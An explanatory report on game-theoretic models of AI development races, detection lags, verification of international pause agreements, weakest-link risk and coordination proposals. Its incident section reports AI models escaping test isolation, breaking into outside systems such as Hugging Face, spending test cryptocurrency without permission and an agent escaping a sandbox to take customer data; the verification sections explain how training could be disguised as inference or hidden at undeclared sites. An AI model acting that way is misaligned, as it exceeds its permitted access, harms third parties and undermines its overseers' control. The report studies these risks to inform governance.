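The left side is the gain before detection and the right side is the loss after it. With C = 3, R = 2, T = 4 and a discount rate of 10% a year, restraint holds if defection is detected within 6.9 years. If secret defection earned 7 a year instead of 4, the limit would be 2.2 years.

This calculation assumes the defector's advantage ends when the rival finds out, but an AI developer would keep the more capable systems it had built in secret.

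### The longest lag that pacing survives

Fudenberg and Koh allow for this lasting advantage in an extension of their model, in which a firm keeps its new systems internal for a time L before releasing them. The systems become visible to the rival, earn profits and create danger only once they are released.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. The rival finds out when the defector releases its first faster system. The rival then starts racing too, but its own faster systems come out only after a further time L. In the meantime, the defector's released systems build up a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety work, and the defector keeps this lead from then on.

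Take the numbers from the earlier example: α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safe level. The value of defecting, B(L), counts from the first release and has two parts:

1. For a time L, the rival's released systems still advance at the pacing speed. The defector's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5, while discounting and the hazard together reduce their value at 3.9. The net rate is 2.4, so this part is worth (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4.
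2. After that, both firms' released systems advance at full speed. Profits grow at α − β = 1, for a net rate of 2.9. The lead raises the defector's profits by a factor of e^(0.5L), so this part is worth e^(0.5L) · e^(−2.9L)/2.9, or e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

Together they give

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

Pacing forever is worth P(0) = 0.4, as before. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L is about 0.61. L is measured in multiples of the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. If that time is ten years, as in the earlier example, the longest tolerable lag is about six years.

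The limit is this generous because cheating gains so little. Even if the rival never responded, a secret race would be worth 0.417, only 4% more than pacing. At a lower hazard, cheating is more attractive and detection has to be much faster:

| Constant hazard above the safe level | Longest lag | With a unit of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2.0 years |
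| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | No limit |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm does better to pace even if its rival races, so pacing doesn't depend on detection. Below 0.5, permanent pacing fails however quickly defection is detected. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every detection lag.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. The extension leaves out any danger from unreleased systems. If they were also dangerous, a secret race would be less attractive to the firm, because the risk would begin before the profits. But the public would face that risk before anyone outside the firm knew about it.

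### Slow news of a stop

A detection lag also delays the news that a rival has stopped racing. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and when one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the other firm keeps racing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to disaster.

In one example, the hazard of disaster is 1 per unit of time while either firm races. Each firm's payoff, per unit of its current profit, is 10 if both stop at once, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and the other never does. If news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach the other, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

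At this hazard, an average delay of fifteen units gives the news only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping is still worthwhile because a shared stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. If the firms discounted the future at a rate of 1 instead of 0.1, a shared stop would be worth only 1.75 times as much as a race, and the longest tolerable average delay would fall to 1.5 units.

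With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each prefers that the other stop first, which causes a delay. The delay is short if the news is fast, because a firm gains little by waiting for its rival to stop first when the rival would stop soon after it anyway.

### When firms doubt that a rival would ever stop

*Racing to Ruin* then adds the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever it learns. Each firm gives some probability, its trust, to the rival being willing to stop. With the payoffs above and an average delay of 2 units, there are three zones:

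| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms may stop at once, but endless racing is also an equilibrium |
| Above 17.4% | Two willing firms are unlikely to race forever |

In the top zone, the chance that two willing firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises. At 50% trust, the limit is 4.4%.

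Better transparency can make the outcome worse before improving it. Suppose trust is 8.3% and the firms have agreed to stop at the same moment. Each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If that proof takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average, waiting for it is too dangerous, so the agreement can hold. If it arrives somewhat faster, waiting is safe enough that each firm waits for the other, and both race forever in every equilibrium. Once the average delay falls below about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow almost at once.

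In this example, the reversal occurs only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never makes an endless race the only outcome. Below 4.7%, even immediate news cannot prevent an endless race. The result therefore supports caution about monitoring between rivals who barely trust each other, but it is not a general reason to prefer secrecy.

### An agreement with a clock

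In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between two states can last if computing power keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Both stop capability research but continue safety research, and a monitor looks for secret advances.

If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader's response window, the time it has to act before the follower's advance becomes decisive, is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart.

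Computing power doubles every six months during the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more chips and closes it faster. The window for detecting the cheating shrinks to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two years.

Each state's payoff is 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the monitor catches a cheat in time, the other state restarts and both get 1.0. With a probability q of timely detection, cheating does not pay as long as

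1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

which means that q must be at least 32%.

The monitor makes findings at a rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w. But monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither state will accept m above 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

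| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each state worse off than the race, which pays 1.0. Self-interest can therefore support cooperation only up to month 18.9. That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

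| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both states do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

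Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, and so more valuable relative to cheating. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring is the point at which the model stops applying, because after that too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the states' payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The finding that the window shrinks while chips accumulate is more robust, since it holds in every variant Gan tries with a positive starting window. It also suggests that an agreement would last longer if it limited the growth of computing power as well as its use.

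The game also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses the top human experts. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. This assumption helps to explain why the states must detect cheating within months, while the firms in the previous example could tolerate a delay of years. The firms gain a small, lasting profit advantage from a secret race, whereas the states compete for control.

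The threat to restart must also be credible. In Gan's game, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but in the full simulation the chance is 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a secret advance, so no amount of monitoring deters one. Six months of safety research lower the risk enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

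A 32% chance of detection may also be too low for a government that wants to prevent an advance as well as remove the incentive for one. A state that cheats anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives a target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. In Gan's game, 90% detection would require six times as much monitoring at the start and cost each state 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth.

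### What inspectors can check

In Gan's example, a monitor needs about a one-in-three chance of finding a secret programme within a year, and later needs the same chance within seven months. Whether existing methods could achieve this depends mostly on where the programme runs.

A count of chips is the usual starting point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. By its estimate, much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. It concludes that a site with the power of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would be difficult to hide, but that a hidden one cannot be ruled out with full confidence.

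Inspectors can do more at a site they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists cameras that guard against tampering or chip removal, checks of a building's design, and records from suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously monitor chip use at declared sites. It notes that the IAEA already uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections.

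Inspectors would also need to distinguish training, which produces a new model, from inference, which runs a finished one. Both use the same chips but draw on power and memory in different patterns. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a program that learned from readings on nine chips identified new, undisguised workloads on those chips with 100% accuracy. The researchers then disguised training as inference in several ways and retrained the program to resist each disguise.

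A state could go further to avoid detection than such tests account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state could slow its training until the readings looked like inference. This might take twice the time or twice the chips, which a government might accept. According to the paper, it is therefore unclear whether these checks would work between states. The experiments are also small compared with a data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a single type of chip, Nvidia's H200 NVL.

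Outside evaluators could shorten the lag that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model by learning about a new system before its release. Fudenberg and Koh cite a pilot assessment, published by the evaluation group METR in May 2026, of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. But an evaluator inside a laboratory cannot report on a project at a site that the company or state keeps secret.

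Finding such a site depends on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends rewards for people who reveal hidden data centres, but notes that public information gives little idea of how small a site the agencies could find. Detection speed is therefore most uncertain for the sites that a cheat has most reason to use.

A defector will choose the route with the least risk of discovery. Suppose inspectors catch 95% of secret advances at declared sites in time, but only 20% at hidden ones. In Gan's game, an equally fast advance at a hidden site would be worth 2.76 on average, more than the 2.5 from holding back, so the checks at declared sites would not deter it. A hidden site would probably have fewer chips, but that might not slow research much. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power for research only doubles its pace, so a quarter of the chips would still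 allow half the pace.

### False alarms

Gan's monitor never flags an innocent state, but real checks sometimes would. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), all five non-training loads that resembled training were misclassified as training. One was ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular waves.

Even a low rate of false alarms can end an agreement if each alarm restarts the race. If the chance of a false alarm is 2% each month, the chance of at least one in two years is 38%. Most alarms may also be false if cheating is rare. For example, if a rival cheats in 1% of months and the monitor detects 90% of those cases, only 31% of alarms would be genuine at the same false-alarm rate.

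A stricter standard of proof reduces this problem but misses more cheating. Requiring two independent checks to agree lowers the chance of a false alarm in two years to about 1%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real case from 90% to 81%. The second check also takes time, leaving less of the response window. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance (2026)* makes a similar choice for one of its tests, setting the threshold so that no real inference or non-AI work in its data is classified as training.

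### The security cost of openness

In Gan's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness a state needs to prove compliance can threaten its security. An inspector who can verify what a data centre is doing may also learn how to sabotage it or copy its methods.

Better checks can require more of this openness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving inspectors temporary access to a site's code so they can train their classifier on accurate examples. This would make the classifier more reliable, but the code might be among the secrets a developer most wants to protect.

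Gan's cost of monitoring covers resources but not the loss of security. If each state also lost a fixed 0.5 in security, the amount it was willing to pay for monitoring would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. The shortest workable response window would then rise from 6.89 to 10.3 months, and cooperation would become impossible shortly before month 6. With a loss above 0.64, neither state would sign.

### Why monitoring must cover every capable actor

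The million untraced chips are about 5% of the total. If the danger depended on everyone's combined activity, as with greenhouse gas emissions, inspectors who could watch the other 95% would control most of the danger. In a single-defector model, the remaining 5% could be enough for a catastrophe. A million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 each.

As with independent accidents, the difficulty also grows with the number of capable actors. If each has a 5% chance of trying to advance secretly despite the agreement, and the monitor stops 90% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% with two actors and 9.5% with twenty.

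If only the leader's capability sets the risk, inspectors have more time to discover the secret programme of an actor that is far behind. But that time shrinks as computing power spreads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that training is becoming easier to divide among many smaller sites. If developers could break the rules with networks of thousands of consumer devices, checks that focus on AI chips would miss them.

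## Does catastrophe from AI really depend on the least careful developer?

Monitors have to cover every capable actor only if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. In the usual argument that one could, given by AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme on AI risk, bad decisions by a small minority, or even by one organisation with good intentions, might be enough. In its main example, a single organisation deploys a highly capable system that pursues harmful goals. In another, many businesses, though only a small share of the total, deploy less capable systems with harmful goals.

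Only the first example is a single-defector model. In the second, the danger depends on how many businesses take the risk.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks how many actors it takes to cause a disaster with a new technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

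He describes four ways this could happen:

| Bostrom's example | Who can cause the devastation |
|---|---|
| Easy nukes: anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A small fraction of a very large number of people |
| Safe first strike: whoever attacks first can destroy the other side's weapons | Any of a few powerful states |
| Worse global warming: ordinary activities heat the planet by 15 to 20°C | Only a great many actors together |
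| Surprising strangelets: a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Whoever runs the experiment, even with everyone's consent |

Bostrom's clearest single-defector case is a hypothetical biological agent that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. Even if nuclear weapons were easy to make, devastating civilisation would take hundreds of people, each destroying a city.

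One actor's extra caution would do almost nothing to prevent the "easy nukes" or "worse global warming" scenarios, and might not help much with the "safe first strike" scenario. It could prevent the physics disaster, but only if less careful experimenters did not go on to run the same experiment.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, halving the group covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth of the range, and so cuts the risk by about 10%. If the range is six powers of ten, the reduction is about 5%.

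Bostrom considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

### Accidents in testing and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

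OpenAI was running these tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring it used on many of its training runs. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. METR and the research group Redwood published an independent 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

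An earlier incident led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

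The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records similar accidents at Google and Meta. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and a Meta model hacked one. None of the incidents at the four developers was catastrophic.

Accidents at four leading developers within a few months suggest that the danger does not come from one unusually reckless company. But the number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company looks and how much it reveals, so a developer with no reported incidents may be careful or may not have looked. Anthropic found its cases by searching its records, while Google disclosed its own after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

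The amount of testing matters too. Break-ins occurred in six of the runs Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer would expect about 43 break-ins in a million such runs, so a careful developer that tests heavily could cause more accidents than a careless one that tests little. The rate is only a rough guide, because four of the six break-ins came from the same flawed scenario. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed seven incidents of misaligned behaviour in October, including the unauthorised use of test cryptocurrency.

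The accidents were not independent, either. The security company Irregular ran the tests involved at Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it attributed Meta's accident to the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A shared supplier, like a shared hidden flaw, makes the chance of at least one accident lower than the formula for independent chances implies. But a mistake by the supplier can affect all three developers at once, however careful each is in its own work.

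Accidents can also start outside the leading companies. In November, the software company WorkOS attributed a theft of customer records to an AI agent that had escaped from an outside researcher's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). The risk of such accidents grows with the number of organisations that run capable agents and with how much they run them. The formula for many small chances describes this risk better than the weakest-link rule, provided it counts shared suppliers and methods only once.

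### Misuse of a released or stolen model

The agent in the WorkOS case used ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through the stages of a cyberattack. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user connects one. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* summarises a November 2026 FBI warning that, although ARTEX works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, attackers mostly used Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These were capable and cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when users described the work as security testing.

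Attackers look for the weakest link. If one company refuses to help them, they can turn to another's model, so extra caution by an already careful company achieves little.

However, attackers also need a model that is capable enough for the attack, so the least careful developer determines the danger only for attacks that its model can carry out. Suppose model A has a capability of 10 and strict safeguards, B has a capability of 8 and weak safeguards, and C has a capability of 4 and no safeguards. Attackers can use C for an attack that requires a capability of 3. For one that requires 7, they need A or B, and they choose B because its safeguards are weaker. For one that requires 9, they need A, so the danger depends only on A's safeguards.

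As weaker models improve, they become capable of harder attacks. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, researchers at Huawei released a language model comparable in size to GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, and within another half-year about six developers had done so. Size is only a rough guide to ability, and the pace may have changed since. In August 2026, OpenAI expected many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face incident. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta show that at least four developers already had models able to break into outside systems, though some of the break-ins required only simple techniques.

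A release is also hard to undo. ARTEX's author withdrew it in October 2026 because of the attacks, but modified copies continued to spread. Copies of a model can likewise keep spreading once its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Theft can have the same effect even if the developer never intended to release the weights. The weakest link may then be a company that is very careful about how its model behaves but protects its weights poorly.

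The attacks have caused serious but limited harm. In South Korea, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency had dealt with numerous AI-driven attacks on public bodies and critical infrastructure. A series of major outages in the United States coincided with the FBI's warning, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence that ARTEX had caused them.

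Harms like these add up across many attacks. Misuse becomes a single-defector problem only if one successful attack is enough for a catastrophe, as with Bostrom's biological agent. The cyberattacks of 2026 provide evidence about how attackers choose their tools, but not about whether AI can enable a small group to cause a catastrophe.

### Loss of control

Loss of control here means that a system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. To threaten everyone, the system would also have to overcome the rest of the world's defences, which may require capabilities that only a few developers have. Blomquist and colleagues think that most risks may originate from a handful of countries. If so, the risk depends on the least careful developer near the frontier rather than the least careful developer anywhere.

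The number of developers who could cause a disaster depends on how long it takes to learn to build powerful AI safely. AI Safety Fundamentals expects people to learn this some time after they learn to build powerful AI at all. Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous level of capability now, and others follow after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. If a safe method arrives after five months and everyone adopts it, only the leader has had the chance to cause a disaster. If it arrives after 20 months, four developers have had that chance.

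A careful leader might also provide a best-shot good by using its lead to protect everyone else, for example by using its AI to find and repair security flaws before a less advanced system can exploit them. Suppose that 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. The probability that at least one does is 88%. If the leader eliminates its own risk, this falls only to 86%. If it instead provides a defence that independently stops each escaped system 90% of the time, the probability that at least one gets through is 18%.

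The evidence on defence is mixed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model published a harmful software package in a public registry. The registry's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Two of the three organisations that the models broke into had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them. Anthropic has not reported whether the third had noticed, because it was still trying to reach that organisation. In December, the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous AI attacker, but related attacks obtained login credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

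Defence has weakest links too. According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, and it can break into a poorly protected supplier to reach that supplier's customers. Some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, which leaves defenders little time to respond. A leader's defensive tools would therefore have to reach even the least protected organisations and work quickly.

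Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that defences are ready before the danger or soon after it. But he notes that this does not solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence even once both are mature. A leader also has to control its own system to protect others. If it loses control, nobody else may be able to contain that system, and the situation is then close to the rule in which only the winner counts.

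### AI safety as several kinds of public good

Blomquist and colleagues do not place AI safety in a single category. Blomquist and colleagues assign different parts of it to the three rules that Hirshleifer described:

- Common standards for assessing safety require a combined effort. Developers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules.
- Basic safety and monitoring follow the weakest-link rule. Every country where developers build or deploy AI needs them, just as every country needs to watch for new diseases.
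- Technical breakthroughs are best-shot goods. One example would be a better way to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended.

The same measure can also follow different rules at different stages. Discovering a better method of control is a best-shot good, because only one team needs to succeed. But the method protects only the systems whose developers use it, so adoption is a weakest-link good if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

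Sharing a safety breakthrough carries another risk, because safety research often makes systems more capable too. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of methods for understanding how a model works, which could improve oversight but also make more dangerous applications possible. A leader that shares such a method might help careless developers reach the frontier sooner.

### Which model fits which harm?

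The rules that suit the different harms are:

| Harm | Whose conduct matters most | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in testing or internal use | Everyone who runs capable agents | Many small chances, with some shared causes |
| Many limited attacks with AI | Everyone who releases or fails to protect a useful model | Sum of separate harms |
| One attack that is enough for a catastrophe | The least guarded developer whose model is capable enough | Weakest link |
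| Loss of control that others cannot contain | The least careful developer near the frontier | Weakest link |
| Loss of control that only the leader's system could make catastrophic | The leader | Winner alone |

Several measurements would help to decide between these models. One is the lag between developers, which should be measured for specific dangerous abilities because a model can be far behind in general and still be good enough for a particular attack. Researchers would then need to compare this lag with the time it takes to build and spread a defence.

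Incident rates would show whether the danger is concentrated in one developer. They would be comparable only if they counted incidents per run and every company searched for them equally thoroughly. Even then, the developer with the most frequent small accidents might not be the one most likely to cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe could require abilities that most of the systems in those accidents lack.

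Researchers could test for shared flaws by giving different developers' systems the same safety tests. If two systems each fail 10% of the tests and their failures are independent, they should fail together on about 1% of them. If they fail together on close to 10%, they have nearly the same weaknesses, and counting them as separate sources of danger would overstate the risk.

How attackers respond to stronger guardrails is a test of the weakest-link rule for misuse. Suppose DeepSeek strengthened its guardrails. If attackers switched to another model and remained as effective, the change would have achieved little, because the next weakest developer was almost as weak. If successful attacks fell and stayed lower, that would mean much of the danger had come from DeepSeek's models.

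For loss of control, the most useful experiment would test whether defences run by the newest AI systems can stop older systems in a sealed environment. If the defences reliably stopped systems a year old, a reckless developer a year behind the leader would be much less of a threat to everyone. If they often failed, each new developer to reach that level would be another potential single defector.

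## What do the models imply for proposals to coordinate?

If every developer near the frontier is a potential single defector, an agreement to hold back has to restrain all of them. Some proposals ask each actor to hold back if the others do. Others change what an actor gains by going ahead, change who can take part in the race, or threaten to stop whoever defects. A promise of joint restraint may be enough in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs must also change.

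### Restraint if others join in

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

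Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, but in a coordination game each lab would slow down if it saw all the others do so.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

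1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the second would need an antitrust waiver, and the third rises through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he does not use "pacing" to mean that training should stop.

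Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support for the proposal, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to the plan. At intermediate levels of danger, two firms that can see each other's progress can keep to a safe pace without a regulator, and embedded evaluators could let them see that progress sooner. But an evaluator who reports only to the company's own board does not shorten the detection lag, because the rival learns nothing. If the firms believe the hazard is low, permanent pacing fails no matter how much they can see of each other's progress.

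The rivals' endorsements are weak evidence that they would hold back, since even a developer that intends to race gains when its competitors hold back. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is stronger evidence, because access puts trade secrets at risk. That risk also limits how fully companies keep such promises. In December, thezvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were admitting evaluators but not giving them full employee-like access, because the labs had intellectual property to hide.

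In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also wants limits on how fast AI can build its own successors, and a way to pace the whole frontier. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

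Amodei also describes a way for caution to spread without any agreement among companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If careful firms attract better staff, they benefit from caution even while rivals race. The evidence is Amodei's own account, however, and he concedes that the method works best for a leading company, whose position also speeds up the field.

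### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists four layers of oversight. Each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

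These terms concern how carefully each company develops AI, not how fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves. Better controls could lower the risk at any given level of capability, but in Polborn's model, developers respond to safer technology by becoming more reckless, which can return the risk to its old level. The accord also leaves out DeepSeek, whose models attackers preferred in the ARTEX cases, so it does not cover the weakest link for that kind of misuse.

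At the signing, Trump said superintelligence would have a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place. In Tan's model, that belief makes states deploy at an expected loss.

### Agreements between states

In Gan's summary of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development at the level of the top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty against premature superintelligence also relies on inspectors, who would monitor the use of chips at declared sites.

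Conditions favour cooperation when two parties have a large common stake. If both consider the danger high enough, they are in a coordination game, and a verified agreement assures each that the other will cooperate. The difficulty is making cooperation last, since Plan A's pause runs for 60 months, whereas cooperation in Gan's main example holds for fewer than 19 months, or fewer than 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

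The choice of what to limit also matters, because it affects whether the parties can check compliance. Amodei cites the US–Soviet SALT agreements as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped, but nobody outside a data centre can measure a rate of self-improvement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. A cap on chips fits these precedents better than a cap on progress, although developers could still advance under a chip cap by improving their algorithms.

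Governments had agreed on much less by late 2026. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline doesn't limit development, but it could bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together. That matters because one side's optimism is enough to start a race.

Amodei would combine cooperation with export controls on chips. *The New Indian Express* argues that the two are in tension, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Gan's results favour the controls, because a follower with slower research needs longer to catch up, which leaves more time to discover cheating. These points can both be right, since controls make an agreement easier to enforce but give the laggard no reason to sign. The reaction in *Global Times* suggests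 that they may give it a reason to refuse.

### Clauses that wait for everyone

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until a set number of actors have joined. It fits Barrett's general argument that environmental treaties work when their own terms make countries want to join and comply.

A clause that delays restraint until every actor has signed removes the danger of being the only one to hold back. In the yes-or-no game, restraint costs 1 and brings 2 if everyone holds back. Without the clause, a member of a group of 16 must be at least 95.5% sure that each of the others will hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. With it, provided signatories keep their word, an actor who signs gains 1 if the rest sign too and loses nothing if they don't, so signing is worthwhile at any level of trust above zero.

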